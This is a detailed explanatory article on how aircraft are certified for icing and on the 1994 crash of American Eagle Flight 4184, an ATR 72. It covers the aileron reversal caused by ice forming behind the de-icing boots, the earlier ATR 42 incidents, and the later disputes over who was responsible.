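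The convention is to use a median drop diameter of 20 microns to calculate how much ice builds up and 40-micron drops to calculate how far back it reaches. In Jeck's example, a small wing section moving at 150 knots through a cloud with 0.5 grams of water per cubic metre would collect a quarter of an inch of ice in about seven minutes. If the rate stayed constant, it would collect about 1.6 inches in a 45-minute hold.

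Engineers can check such calculations in an icing tunnel, a wind tunnel that sprays supercooled water at a model or a full-sized part. They can control and repeat the conditions, but only within the range the tunnel can produce. Jeck noted in 2002 that NASA's Icing Research Tunnel could not produce much less than 0.5 grams of water per cubic metre of air at 100 to 150 knots. More than 90% of natural encounters with layer cloud between 0 and −10 °C involve less water than that. A 24-minute exposure in the tunnel at 150 knots would exceed 99% of those encounters.

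A test can therefore be very severe in one variable and ordinary in another. Jeck describes seven tests that had the same water content, drop size and temperature but lasted from 3 to 25 minutes. On the standard Appendix C graph, all seven are a single point just above the limit. When he accounted for distance, the 3-minute test was below the limit, and the others exceeded it by more the longer they lasted.

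Flight in natural icing tests the whole aeroplane, including interactions that a tunnel model may not reproduce, but suitable weather is hard to find. Half of the time, layer cloud contains less than 0.15 to 0.2 grams of water per cubic metre, and a test crew will find more than 0.4 or 0.45 grams in only about one encounter in ten. Jeck considers it unrealistic to expect very high water contents unless the crew find one of the few suitable cloud systems by chance. Even in those clouds, the instruments that measure water content and drop size need expert attention. Natural icing flights can confirm that the protection works and may expose a fault in the analysis, but they seldom reach the edges of the envelope.

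To get closer to those edges, test crews can fly behind a tanker aircraft that sprays water into the air. The FAA's *Compliance of Transport Category Airplanes with Certification Requirements* (2014), a guide to acceptable methods, calls the resulting ice "artificial ice", meaning real ice made by artificial means.

An artificial ice *shape* is a solid copy of the ice that engineers have predicted. They attach it to the wing or tail, and test pilots fly the aircraft in clear air. The shape doesn't melt or break off, so the pilots can measure the stall speed and control forces with the worst predicted ice in place, and can repeat the manoeuvre the next day. But the engineers choose where to put the shape, so if their analysis places no ice behind the de-icing boots, the pilots won't find out how ice there affects the controls.

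According to the FAA, the ATR 72's certification included both flights in natural icing and flights with artificial ice shapes. The methods partly made up for each other's weaknesses, since the natural flights used real weather and the artificial shapes provided severe, repeatable ice. But both took their conditions from Appendix C, so agreement between them was not evidence of how the aircraft would perform in drops larger than Appendix C covers.

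### Does the envelope cover 99% of encounters?

The FAA says that Appendix C was designed to include all but the most severe 1% of icing encounters, but the technical papers support a narrower claim.

In 1949 Jones and Lewis wrote that the statistical work was not yet advanced enough to estimate the likelihood of meeting a given condition, so they claimed no percentage and listed the estimate as a task for later research. The figures that became Appendix C therefore predate the probability estimates.

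*A Probability Analysis of the Meteorological Factors Conducive to Aircraft Icing* (Lewis and Bergrun, 1952) used flight data from the United States to look for combinations of water content, drop size and temperature that were equally unlikely. *NACA-TN-2738* (icinganalysis, 2023) summarises their finding that the 1949 design values had a probability of 0.001 of being exceeded in any one icing encounter. The values therefore covered 99.9% of encounters, and the chance of exceeding them was a tenth of that implied by the FAA's figure.

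Jeck uses the number 99% for a different quantity. In his account, the curves are supposed to show the 99th percentile of water content, averaged over the standard distance, for a given temperature and drop size. For example, out of a hundred layer clouds at −10 °C with 25-micron drops, about 99 should hold less than 0.30 grams of water per cubic metre. The percentile doesn't measure how many clouds have 25-micron drops, or how often an aeroplane meets drops of 200 microns.

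The later measurements that Jeck analysed cover drop size, but only within supercooled clouds, so they can't be used to estimate how often freezing rain occurs. In layer clouds between 0 and −10 °C, about 12% of encounters had a median drop diameter above 20 microns and 2% had one above 30. Large drops were uncommon and did not persist over long distances.

Research crews went looking for ice and often crossed the same cloud several times when they found it. icinganalysis' *Meteorology publications by Porter Perkins* reproduces a warning that such flights cannot show how often a scheduled airliner would meet particular conditions. *Statistical Survey of Icing Data Measured on Scheduled Airline Flights* (Perkins, 1955) addressed this with readings from airliners in regular service over the United States and Canada, but the meters recorded the rate of icing and not the size of the drops.

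The 99% figure is best read as a rough statement that conditions beyond the envelope are rare, not as a measured share of airline encounters. It also combines two ways of being outside the envelope. A cloud with 10% more water than the limit puts slightly more ice where engineers expected it, while freezing drizzle may contain less water than the limit for ordinary cloud and still put ice where the aircraft has no protection.

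### Adding the risk inside and outside

Even if the FAA's figure were exact, covering 99% of encounters would not mean covering 99% of the danger. The chance of losing an aeroplane in an icing encounter has two parts:

P(loss) = P(inside) × P(loss given inside) + P(outside) × P(loss given outside)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 99% of encounters are inside the envelope, where testing has reduced the chance of a loss to 1 in 100 million. The other 1% are outside, where the chance is 1 in 10,000. Then:

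- inside: 0.99 × 0.00000001 = 0.0000000099
- outside: 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001

About 100 of every 101 losses would happen in the 1% of encounters that the tests left out. Halving the time the aeroplane spends outside the envelope would therefore cut the total risk almost in half, while making the aeroplane ten times safer inside the envelope would reduce the total by less than 1%.

This result holds despite the uncertainty over the 99% figure. With Lewis and Bergrun's 99.9% coverage, the outside term would still be about ten times the inside one. The two would be equal only if the envelope covered about 99.99% of encounters, and nobody had data good enough to establish that.

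Airlines would also be slow to discover the problem from experience. At these invented rates, a fleet would have about a million icing encounters for each loss, so a fleet with 1,000 encounters a week would lose an aeroplane every 19 years on average. In 1969 Lewis recommended basing future changes to the icing criteria mainly on operating experience instead of more weather data, since the criteria had "stood the test of use". This is sensible advice for common conditions, where trouble would show up quickly. But when the conditions are rare, one would expect a decade without accidents even if the aeroplane were dangerous outside its envelope.

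The result depends most on the chance of a loss outside the envelope, which Appendix C tests do not measure. According to the FAA, the industry believed before Flight 4184 that an aeroplane designed to Appendix C would have enough margin for all icing conditions. For most large airliners, service experience has supported this. If such an aeroplane had only a 1 in 10 million chance of being lost in each encounter outside the envelope, the outside term would be a tenth of the inside term, and the 1% would hardly matter. The FAA identifies aeroplanes with de-icing boots and controls moved only by the pilots' strength as particularly vulnerable, yet these could pass the same tests and receive the same approval as the large airliners.

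## The crash of American Eagle Flight 4184

The ATR 72 had de-icing boots and manually moved controls, including its ailerons, the hinged panels near the wing tips that roll an aeroplane. On 31 October 1994, an ATR 72 that had been in airline service for seven months was flying from Indianapolis to Chicago as American Eagle Flight 4184. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, recovered both flight recorders. Its report, *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996), reconstructs the flight from them, almost second by second towards the end.

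### From the hold to the ground

Worsening weather was slowing arrivals at Chicago, so controllers kept the flight on the ground for 42 minutes before it took off at 14:55. The first officer, who was flying, had 3,657 hours in ATRs, and the captain had 1,548. At about 15:18 they levelled off at 10,000 feet, and a controller told them to hold near Roselawn, Indiana, flying circuits until Chicago could accept them. They had used the de-icing boots during the descent but switched them off at 15:23, just before entering the hold.

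The crew flew the first circuit at about 175 knots with the flaps retracted. Flaps are panels at the back of the wing that, when extended, give more lift at the same angle of attack. Without them the nose sat high, and at 15:33 the captain remarked on the "high deck angle" in the turns. The pilots agreed to extend the flaps to 15 degrees, and the angle of attack fell from 5 degrees to about zero. (These angles are readings from the aeroplane's sensor vanes, which run about 1.6 times the angle of the fuselage itself.)

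At 15:41 an alert chimed. The crew switched the boots back on and raised the propeller speed to the setting for icing. Seven minutes later one of the pilots said, "I'm showing some ice now." The captain went to the lavatory at 15:49 and returned at 15:54. At 15:55:42 the first officer said, "we still got ice", and neither pilot mentioned the ice again.

At 15:56:16 the controller cleared the flight down to 8,000 feet. The crew began the descent with the engines at idle and the autopilot engaged. At 15:57:21 the speed reached 186 knots, one knot above the limit for flaps at 15 degrees, and a warning sounded. The crew retracted the flaps. The autopilot was holding a fixed rate of descent, so it raised the nose to replace the lift the flaps had provided.

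At 15:57:33, as the aeroplane passed 9,130 feet, its angle of attack rose through 5 degrees and the ailerons began to move. Half a second later they had swung to 13.4 degrees, close to their 14-degree stop, in the direction that rolls the aeroplane right. The autopilot disconnected, and the aeroplane rolled to a bank of 77 degrees.

The aeroplane then partly recovered. Its nose had dropped, which brought the angle of attack below 3.5 degrees, and the ailerons returned almost to neutral. The pilots started rolling back towards level, but they were also raising the nose. At 15:57:38, with the aeroplane still banked 59 degrees, the angle of attack rose above 5 degrees again. The ailerons swung over a second time, and the aeroplane rolled right at more than 50 degrees per second.

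This roll lasted nine seconds and took the aeroplane through about one and a quarter turns. First the captain and then the first officer pulled back hard on the controls, a natural response to a falling nose. This kept the angle of attack above 5 degrees, which kept the ailerons deflected. Once the bank exceeded 90 degrees, pulling also directed the wing's lift towards the ground. When the pull eased at 15:57:45, the angle of attack dropped and the ailerons worked normally again.

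By then the aeroplane was nearly upside down. It passed 6,000 feet with its nose 60 degrees below the horizon, and the pilots rolled it towards level while pulling out at 2 g and then 3 g. They probably came out of the cloud at about 2,100 feet, saw the ground and pulled harder. The speed was 375 knots, about 115 knots above the maximum operating speed, and the load passed 3.7 g. For an aeroplane of the ATR 72's maximum weight, the formula in § 25.337 gives a minimum limit load of about 2.5 g, and so an ultimate load of about 3.8 g. The outer 10 feet of each wing and the horizontal tail broke off just above a soybean field about 24 seconds after the first roll, and all 68 people on board died.

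### How the ridge formed

Nobody had measured the cloud that the flight was holding in, so the NTSB's investigators estimated the size of its drops from the strength of the echo on a weather radar 46 nautical miles away. Assuming a water content of between 0.1 and 1 gram per cubic metre, they calculated diameters of about 100 to 2,000 microns. For drops of a single size, the echo is proportional to the water content times the cube of the diameter, so a tenfold error in the assumed water content changes the calculated diameter by a factor of only about 2.2.

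A review team of FAA and French specialists estimated a lower range of drop sizes, about 40 to 400 microns. The two estimates differ on the proportions of freezing rain and drizzle, but both include drops far larger than the 50 microns at which Appendix C ends. The NTSB also estimated that the water content at times approached 1 gram per cubic metre, roughly six times the highest Appendix C limit for layer cloud with 40-micron drops.

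Extending the flaps let these large drops strike even further back on the wing. A wing with its flaps extended needs a smaller angle of attack to produce the same lift. As the angle decreases toward zero, the leading edge shelters less of the upper surface behind it from the oncoming drops. When NASA's icing specialists tested a wing section very like the ATR 72's in their icing tunnel, reducing the angle of attack moved the rear limit of the ice further back on the upper surface and further forward on the lower one.

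They also found that the ice reached further back with larger drops, wetter air or higher temperatures, up to the point where the water ran off without freezing. The air around Flight 4184 was at about −3 °C, warm enough for some of the water to flow back before it froze. ATR, the aeroplane's manufacturer, had flown in natural icing for the original certification but collected no data near the 0 °C edge of Appendix C.

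The boots covered roughly the first 7% of the wing's upper surface, measured from the leading edge to the trailing edge. They inflated automatically every one or three minutes, depending on the setting, so they would have inflated between 5 and 16 times between 15:41 and the first roll. According to the FAA, this removed only part of the ice and left a ridge behind the boots. A boot that works perfectly can therefore contribute to the hazard, because it clears the leading edge but leaves an abrupt step of ice where its coverage ends.

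The flight had spent about 39 minutes at 10,000 feet, 24 of them with the flaps extended. ATR had shown that the aeroplane could safely hold in icing for 45 minutes, so certification had covered that duration. But the ice shapes used in that demonstration represented a cloud with 22-micron drops.

### How the aileron reversed

Cables and rods connect the ATR 72's control wheels to its ailerons, without hydraulic power. The force a pilot feels therefore comes largely from the hinge moment, the air's turning force on each aileron about its hinge. To keep this force manageable, the designers added horns and tabs, small surfaces that use the airflow to help move the aileron. The system was light, simple and cheap to build. But it keeps the pilot's effort small by making large air forces nearly cancel, and a change in the airflow can upset that balance.

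In normal flight, the air resists an aileron's movement away from neutral, so moving it further takes steadily more force. Separated flow can make the air assist the movement instead. NASA's tests showed that, with ice on the wing's upper surface, separation began at the trailing edge and spread forward as the angle of attack increased. Because the aileron sits at the trailing edge, the separated flow reaches it early, and the changed pressures can then lift its rear edge.

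The NTSB's *Response to Petitions for Reconsideration* (2002), which answers objections from ATR and the French regulator, defines a *hinge moment reversal* as a change in the sign of the aileron's hinge moment. On the affected wing, a stable moment that pushes the aileron's trailing edge down becomes an unstable one that pulls it up.

The linkage between the ailerons explains why a reversal on one side is so powerful. When one aileron goes up, the other goes down. Let L and R be the moments pressing the left and right trailing edges down. They oppose each other through the linkage, and what remains is

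L − R.

Suppose each moment is 10, in invented units. The remainder is zero and the ailerons stay level. If the flow over the right aileron separates and R becomes −10, the remainder is 10 − (−10) = 20. The two moments now add instead of cancelling, so they lift the right aileron and lower the left one, and the aeroplane rolls to the right.

The ridge of ice had been on the wing for some time before the crew lost aileron control. With the flaps extended and the angle of attack near zero, the airflow could stay attached to the wing behind the ridge. Retracting the flaps raised the angle of attack but left the ice in place. As the angle rose through 5 degrees, the flow behind the ridge separated in front of the right aileron. In the recorder data, each later crossing of that angle matches a loss or a return of aileron control. The crew were therefore most at risk when they retracted the flaps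 and left the configuration in which the ice had formed.

Stall protection did not help because its thresholds were too high. The ATR 72's stick shaker normally activated at an angle of attack of 18.1 degrees, but switching on the ice protection lowered the threshold to 11.2 degrees with the flaps retracted. Engineers had chosen the lower threshold for a wing carrying Appendix C ice. On a clean ATR 72 wing, hinge moment reversal occurred at about 27 degrees, well above both thresholds. The ridge of ice lowered that angle to 5 degrees, more than 6 degrees below the shaker's lower threshold.

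According to the revised findings of the NTSB (2002), keeping the wings level at the start of the reversal would have taken about 60 pounds of force on the control wheel, the maximum that certification standards allowed for a brief period. That limit concerns strength and takes little account of surprise. The force came without warning while the autopilot was flying, and the NTSB concluded that it would most likely have prevented a timely recovery. The FAA and French review team proposed allowing pilots three seconds to recognise such an event, as certification already did for autopilot failures in cruise. An aeroplane rolling at 50 degrees per second, the rate of the second roll, turns through 150 degrees in that time.

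### Reproducing the failure

The recorder data showed that the ailerons had moved at more than 50 degrees per second. That speed alone ruled out several explanations, because a pilot could move them at only about 30 degrees per second, a runaway trim motor at 37 and the autopilot's motor at 9. After examining other mechanical causes too, the NTSB and the other parties to the investigation agreed that only aerodynamic forces on the ailerons could explain the movement.

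ATR then looked for an ice shape that would produce those forces. In a wind tunnel, it found that a strip like three-quarter-inch quarter-round moulding, mounted on the upper surface ahead of the aileron, caused a reversal at very low angles of attack. The strip added little drag, which was important because the flight had lost very little speed in the hold. A ridge across a short stretch of wing could therefore severely impair roll control with almost no effect on the aeroplane's performance.

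ATR also fixed strips to a real ATR 72 and ran it along a runway at up to 100 knots. Strips placed unevenly on the two wings produced the uneven reversal that the investigators suspected. ATR reported similar behaviour from a Fokker F-27, a Saab 340 and an Embraer 120, but it judged those runs by feel and recorded no figures. ATR had also built the aeroplane that crashed and had an interest in showing that the problem was widespread, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

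The strips showed the effect a ridge could have, but not whether freezing drizzle would build one. To find out, the investigators used a US Air Force tanker to make an icing cloud at Edwards Air Force Base in California in December 1994. An instrumented Learjet sampled the cloud first, and then the ATR 72 flew in it for a planned time. Afterwards the ATR's pilots checked its handling and slowed it from about 175 knots towards a stall, watching the ailerons as the angle of attack increased.

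The crews varied the median drop diameter from 24 to 140 microns, the water content from 0.20 to 0.89 grams per cubic metre, and the temperature from −9.2 to −0.4 °C. In Appendix C conditions, the aeroplane performed as certified. All the ice formed on the working part of the boots, which shed it effectively, and the ailerons behaved normally up to the angle of attack at which the stick pusher acts.

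In freezing drizzle, the boots still cleared the ice on top of them, but a jagged ridge of ice grew near their rear edge. The ridge was 8% of the way from the wing's leading edge to its trailing edge with the flaps retracted, and 9% with the flaps at 15 degrees. Thinner ice continued to about 14%. The ailerons now reversed during the slowdown, at an angle that depended on the flap setting.

| Flaps while the ice formed | Flaps during the slowdown | Angle of attack at reversal | Stick shaker threshold |
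|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | Between 11.2° and 15.3° | 11.2° |
| 15° | 15° | 12° | 12.5° |
| 15° | 0° | 7° to 11° | 11.2° |

With the flaps retracted throughout, the stick shaker would have warned the pilots before the ailerons reversed. If ice formed with the flaps extended, the ailerons could reverse before the shaker activated. The reversals at the lowest angles of attack occurred when ice formed with the flaps extended and the flaps were then retracted, as happened on Flight 4184. After a reversal, the force on the control wheel averaged 30 to 40 pounds, with one momentary peak of 77 pounds.

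The tanker tests did not reproduce the accident exactly. Their lowest reversal angle was 7 degrees, compared with 5 in the accident. The artificial cloud was too narrow to cover the wing, so the ridge extended along only about 40% of the span in front of the ailerons, and it was less sharp than the strips from the wind tunnel. The largest median drop diameter, 140 microns, was at the lower end of the NTSB's estimate for Roselawn. That figure is uncertain because two accepted ways of processing the Learjet's measurements gave results that differed by up to a factor of two. The tests are good evidence that freezing drizzle can build a dangerous ridge behind the boots, but weaker evidence of which drop sizes do so.

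ATR next flew in dry air with artificial ice shapes, as it had for the original certification, but this time it copied the shapes from the ice in the tanker tests, including the ridge behind the boots. With the flaps retracted and the shapes from the 15-degree tests fitted, the aeroplane reproduced the autopilot disconnection, the uncommanded aileron movement and the first roll.

ATR also used these flights to change one property of the ridge at a time. The ridge had to be at least half an inch high to cause an early reversal, but making it higher increased the severity only slightly. Sharp edges lowered the angle at which the aileron reversed and raised the wheel force. A ridge along the full span was not much worse than one along part of it, which is a reason to take the results from the narrow tanker cloud more seriously. Moving the ridge back from 5% to 13% of the wing's chord reduced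 the wheel force. Ice further back is therefore not more dangerous because of its position alone, but the boots cannot remove it.

The tests gave less evidence about why one wing was affected more than the other. One plausible explanation comes from the NASA tunnel tests, in which ice near the freezing point slid and broke off at random places along the wing section. If ice breaks off one wing but stays at the same place on the other, the two ailerons no longer balance. The original certification had not tested uneven ice, since such tests were not normal practice. Nobody could recover the ice that was on Flight 4184.

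A second series of tanker flights, in March 1995, tested de-icing boots that reached 12.5% of the way back across the wing. In conditions like those estimated for Roselawn, no ice formed behind them.

### Why the crew could not tell

The NTSB found that the crew would probably have left the icing if they had seen the ridge, had some other way of knowing that the hold was becoming unsafe, or encountered ice heavy enough to burden the protection system. No test can confirm what the two pilots would have done, but they had responded to the 15:41 chime and the flap warning within seconds, and they talked about the ice as if they thought the equipment was handling it.

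No instrument on board measured the size of the drops. The ATR 72's ice detector was a vibrating probe, about an inch long, under the left wing. Its frequency changed as ice added to its mass, which could indicate that ice was forming but not whether it came from 20-micron or 200-micron drops. ATR and the probe's manufacturer said it might even miss large drops near 0 °C, because they could fail to freeze on it. Once the boots were on, the detector's chime was silenced and only an amber light remained.

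The pilots could also look at a small unheated probe outside the captain's window. It collected ice whenever the aeroplane did, so it only confirmed the icing they already knew about. The ridge was on the wing behind the boots, where they probably couldn't see it.

A loss of speed might have alerted the pilots, but the recorder shows only two small increases in drag, at about 15:33 and 15:51. The autopilot also masked changes in the controls that a pilot flying by hand may feel as ice builds up. The FAA later prohibited the use of the autopilot in severe icing for this reason.

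Information from outside the aeroplane was no better. About 13 reports from other pilots within 100 nautical miles mentioned icing that afternoon, and none rated it worse than moderate. Such ratings describe the effect on the reporting aircraft, and the NTSB pointed out that "light" icing for a Boeing 727 could be "severe" for an ATR 72. The regional forecast warned of icing "in precipitation", which the forecasters meant to include freezing drizzle and freezing rain, but no publication readily available to pilots explained the phrase. The airline had not put the forecast in the crew's flight papers, though the NTSB concluded that reading the forecast would not have significantly changed what the crew did.

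During the tanker tests, drops larger than Appendix C covers left a useful sign, distinctive patterns of ice on the rear part of the cockpit's side windows. The crew of Flight 4184 had not been trained to look for it. A 1992 ATR brochure had described other signs of freezing rain, such as clear ice with an unusual shine, but according to the NTSB, none of these appeared in the tanker tests.

A warning went off as soon as the aircraft exceeded its flap speed limit by one knot. None went off for drops perhaps 40 times as wide as the largest median diameter in Appendix C, because the cockpit did not display the quantities that defined the icing envelope. The French regulator argued that a more attentive crew would have recognised the danger, but even an attentive crew would have needed some sign of it.

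The crew also had no reason to distrust the flaps. Extending them gave a better margin against an ordinary stall, and the flight manual did not address their use in icing. ATR's brochure recommended extending them if the aeroplane had entered freezing rain.

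## What earlier incidents had shown and who was held responsible

ATR had issued that brochure after trouble with the ATR 42, the smaller aeroplane from which it developed the ATR 72. After the Roselawn crash, NTSB investigators reviewed 24 incidents in which ATR 42s had roll-control problems. Graham Warwick reported in *Flight International* that 13 involved icing, five of them in freezing drizzle or freezing rain. American and French investigators agreed that those five flights, like Flight 4184, had been outside the icing envelope. They disagreed about whether the five incidents had given enough warning to prevent the crash.

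### The five incidents

The earliest incident involved Simmons Airlines, which also operated Flight 4184 under the American Eagle name. On 22 December 1988, one of its ATR 42s was approaching Mosinee, Wisconsin, after about ten minutes in freezing rain. It was turning right on autopilot when it began to roll out of the turn by itself. The autopilot disconnected, the ailerons swung to 12.5 degrees, and the aeroplane rolled left to 80 degrees of bank. The crew recovered after losing 600 feet. They first reported that the de-icing boots had been on, but later said the boots had been off.

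In 1991 an Air Mauritius crew over the Indian Ocean and a Ryanair crew over South Wales each briefly lost control in cruise, after ice had slowed their aeroplanes by 8 to 10 knots a minute. Both crews had left the propellers at 77% of full speed, although the manual required 86% in icing. The Ryanair pilots also held the nose up for 12 seconds while the aeroplane was stalled. A British Aerospace ATP, another make of propeller airliner, had a similar upset in the same weather front that day.

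The last two incidents involved Continental Express. On 4 March 1993, one of its ATR 42s flew level for about 15 minutes near Newark, New Jersey, with its boots working. When the autopilot disconnected, the ailerons moved 7 degrees one way and then to the opposite stop. On 28 January 1994, near Burlington, Massachusetts, another crew had set the boots and propellers correctly, but the speed had fallen from 200 knots to 144, below the minimum for icing conditions.

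France's air accident investigator, the Bureau Enquêtes-Accidents (BEA), compared the five incidents in comments that the NTSB published as a second volume of its report. Some of the BEA's figures are below.

| Incident | Phase | Speed at the upset | Angle of attack at the upset | Greatest bank | Boots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosinee, 1988 | Approach | 157 knots | 11.5° | 80° | Off |
| Air Mauritius, 1991 | Cruise | 160 knots | 11° | 40° | Off |
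| Ryanair, 1991 | Cruise | 145 knots | 10° | 50° | On, but late |
| Newark, 1993 | Approach | 170 knots | 7° | 52° | On |
| Burlington, 1994 | Cruise | 144 knots | 11.5° | 54° | On |

All five crews had the flaps retracted, and all recovered. Before 1994, the Ryanair and Newark crews had also reported ice on their cockpit side windows, a usable warning sign that the tanker tests later linked to large drops.

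### Thresholds set for a different kind of ice

The stick pusher on the ATR 42 activated at an angle of attack of 15.3 degrees. According to the NTSB, the ailerons in the five incidents began to move by themselves at lower angles, from 7 degrees at Newark to 12.5 degrees at Mosinee. The rolls therefore began before the pusher could lower the nose. The French figure for Mosinee is a degree lower than the NTSB's because the French recorded the angle at which the autopilot disconnected.

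ATR's engineers explained the thresholds at a meeting two weeks after the Roselawn crash. Some early aileron designs for the ATR 42 had reversed at low angles of attack, and the final design delayed this to about 25 degrees on a clean wing. For an iced wing, the engineers based the thresholds on the angles at which handling deteriorated in the icing certification tests, which used Appendix C ice. They agreed in principle that worse ice could bring the reversal below those thresholds. Because they said this after the crash, it is weak evidence that anyone had analyzed the danger beforehand.

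ATR's chief executive, Antoine Bouvier (1999), gave a different history in his petition asking the NTSB to change its findings. He wrote that ATR had fitted the pusher in case the aeroplane tended to enter a deep stall, in which the wing's disturbed wake covers a high-mounted tail and may prevent recovery. Tests found no such tendency, he wrote, but ATR kept the pusher to signal an ordinary stall clearly. However, ATR's chief engineer had testified that the thresholds were also meant to prevent uncommanded aileron movement. On either account, the thresholds protected the aeroplane only if the ice resembled the ice in the tests.

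### How ATR and the regulators responded

After Mosinee, ATR added vortex generators to the ATR 42, which are small vanes on top of the wing, ahead of the ailerons, that stir faster air down towards the surface and so delay separation. The FAA had temporarily banned autopilot use in icing on the ATR 42, and lifted the ban once American operators had fitted the vanes. ATR also lowered the stall protection thresholds for icing.

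The vanes helped with the kind of stall seen at Mosinee, but the Newark and Burlington incidents happened after ATR had introduced them. The vanes would not have saved Flight 4184 either. The FAA later explained that the airflow had separated around the ailerons, which would have stopped the vanes from working.

ATR also told operators, in a message of 17 January 1989, that freezing rain had changed the forces on the ailerons so much that the autopilot could no longer hold the bank angle. It did not mention ice behind the boots, and it said that the aeroplane had responded correctly once the pilot took over. Six days later Simmons sent its flight crews a memorandum with a full account of the incident, so its pilots had been warned that freezing rain could disconnect the autopilot and roll the aeroplane.

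The brochure followed the two incidents of 1991. It told pilots that freezing rain was beyond the aeroplane's certification and that they should leave it by climbing into warmer air or changing course. ATR sent American Eagle and Simmons 193 copies, enough for each pilot, but Simmons testified that it had not handed them out. The French investigators understood that the airline had put the same information in its manuals. The brochure covered freezing rain but not freezing drizzle, which Bouvier said was not widely understood at the time.

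From 1989 ATR also supplied a flight simulator model of an iced stall, in which the aeroplane rolled abruptly in an unpredictable direction. Pilots could practise levelling the wings after a large wing drop, but the NTSB considered the training inadequate because it did not reproduce ailerons that swung almost to their stops and resisted correction. Bouvier replied that ATR could not have modelled this aileron behaviour before the tanker tests. ATR supplied a freezing drizzle simulation in January 1996.

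### The warning left out of the manual

ATR also proposed new text for the ATR 42 flight manual. The French regulator, the Direction Générale de l'Aviation Civile (DGAC), forwarded it to the FAA on 21 March 1989. The text warned that freezing rain could reduce lift unevenly and make the ailerons harder to move. Crews who entered freezing rain were to switch off the autopilot, increase speed, avoid hard manoeuvring and leave as soon as possible. Canada and Germany adopted this information, but France and the United States did not.

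The FAA required the vortex generators instead because it preferred to remove the source of a problem through design changes rather than give pilots special procedures. The DGAC did not ask for the text because the text dealt with a condition outside the certification requirements.

The FAA's preference for a design change is usually sensible, since a vane works whether or not the pilot has recognised freezing rain. But the change has to work in the conditions that caused the trouble, and nobody had yet run tanker tests in freezing drizzle or rain. The DGAC's reason for leaving the procedure out of the manual is harder to defend. Crews could enter freezing rain by accident, and they would then be without that advice in the conditions where they had least evidence that the aeroplane would cope.

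The ATR 42 manual already said that crews must avoid freezing rain. According to the French comments published by the NTSB, ATR left this sentence out of the ATR 72 manual by mistake. Simmons nevertheless told its pilots that the instruction applied to both aeroplanes.

Adopting the longer text might not have prevented the crash. The NTSB concluded that it would not have given crews enough information to identify or recover from what happened at Roselawn. The text told crews to leave freezing rain, but they would first have had to recognise it. It also advised pilots with flaps extended to fly as close as possible to the flap speed limit. Flight 4184 was holding at about 175 knots with a flap limit of 185, so this advice would not have discouraged its crew from using the flap setting that helped form the ridge.

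### Ordinary stalls or an early warning

ATR, the BEA, the DGAC and the FAA all argued that the earlier incidents were ordinary stalls. They said that one wing lost lift before the other and the aeroplane began to roll. In some of the incidents the ailerons then moved, which they said unpowered ailerons can do in any stall. Flight 4184 had not stalled when it first rolled. Its ailerons moved before the roll began, at an angle of attack less than half the stall warning threshold.

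The French investigators supported this with estimates of lift and drag. In the earlier incidents the aeroplanes had lost more than 20% of their lift, and at Burlington the drag had doubled. A crew can notice the effect of such changes on the airspeed indicator, but Flight 4184 had slowed very little. The investigators argued that nobody could have predicted from stalls at low speed and high angle of attack, with the flaps retracted, that ice formed with the flaps extended would upset the ailerons at an angle of attack of only 5 or 6 degrees.

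The French also pointed out that the NTSB had led the Mosinee investigation, seen ATR's analysis and attributed the incident to an ice-induced stall. They said it made no recommendations. If specialists with the same data missed the aileron problem in 1989, it is harder to say that ATR should have recognised it. But ATR and the regulators, unlike the NTSB, were responsible for keeping the aeroplane safe in service.

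In its 2002 response, the NTSB accepted that the wings had lost some lift before the ailerons moved, but argued that the ailerons were still the main cause of the rolls and had severely limited the pilots' control. The recorders showed the ailerons moving in the direction that opposed recovery whenever the aeroplane passed a particular angle of attack, in some cases faster than a pilot or any onboard system could have moved them. The evidence from the Air Mauritius incident was weaker because the crew had taken over from the autopilot and their own inputs partly hid the effect.

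ATR and the NTSB also measured the incidents against different thresholds. ATR pointed out that four of the five upsets happened at about 11 degrees, close to the stick shaker's setting for icing, where an iced wing would be expected to stall. The NTSB pointed out that all five happened below the stick pusher's setting. It acknowledged that ATR had chosen that setting for Appendix C ice, so it took the rolls as a sign that crews were flying in ice for which the protection was inadequate.

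ATR's explanation fits the Newark incident least well, because the upset began at 7 degrees with the boots working. ATR and the French investigators blamed severe turbulence, which they said made it impossible to isolate any effect of the ice. The NTSB replied that the load factor had varied by only 0.2 either way, too little for severe turbulence, and that the ailerons had moved repeatedly at about the same angle. Gusts could explain one such movement but are a poor explanation for several at the same angle. On that evidence, a version of the Roselawn problem had occurred at Newark 20 months before the crash, although with a different flap setting.

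The NTSB argued that repeated rolls outside the envelope should have led to tests at other speeds and flap settings, including in holding patterns, though it did not claim that ATR should have predicted the exact accident. It added that ATR and the DGAC might have looked for visual signs of large drops, improved the simulator training and considered longer boots. All of this happened after Roselawn. ATR had designed and certified the longer boots within months, so that remedy was within its means.

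After the Burlington aircraft lost an unusual amount of lift despite the correct propeller setting, the DGAC asked ATR to re-examine the calculations it had used to predict ice on the ATR 42. ATR was still doing this work when Flight 4184 crashed nine months later. According to Bouvier, the research concerned ice within Appendix C, so it might not have led ATR to discover the ridge.

### The crew's conduct

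The BEA also held the pilots of Flight 4184 responsible. In its view, they had ignored company instructions to stay out of icing when possible, had never discussed the conditions, and had not reported the ice to controllers, who could have offered them another altitude. It criticised the captain for leaving most of the flying to the first officer and for not imposing a "sterile cockpit", a ban on conversation unrelated to the flight.

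The BEA's most specific charge concerned the 15-degree flap setting. It called the setting unauthorised, because the airline's manual provided for holding only with the flaps retracted, and said the setting had directly contributed to the accident. The tanker tests support the physical part of this claim, since the setting moved the ice further back.

The NTSB answered that neither the manual nor any other publication had warned that extending the flaps in icing was dangerous. Bouvier's petition indirectly supports this point. To show that ATR had not known about the effect, he noted that the company prohibited the setting only after the accident. If the manufacturer did not know, its customers' pilots could hardly have known either.

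The NTSB noted that the captain was away for about five minutes during a quiet part of the flight and had returned before the upset. The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, argued that attentive pilots would have seen nothing unusual, because the ice built up slowly and they probably could not see the ridge.

The parties also disagreed about whether the pilots could have recovered. The BEA and ATR said flight tests had shown that pilots could recover from the first roll. But the test pilots knew what was coming, and the NTSB maintained that an average airline pilot without that knowledge would not have recovered.

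### What the NTSB changed in 2002

The DGAC petitioned the NTSB in November 1996, with the FAA's support, and ATR followed in 1999. On 13 September 2002 the NTSB granted the petitions in part. The changes to the 1996 report included seven revised findings, two deleted passages and a new probable cause.

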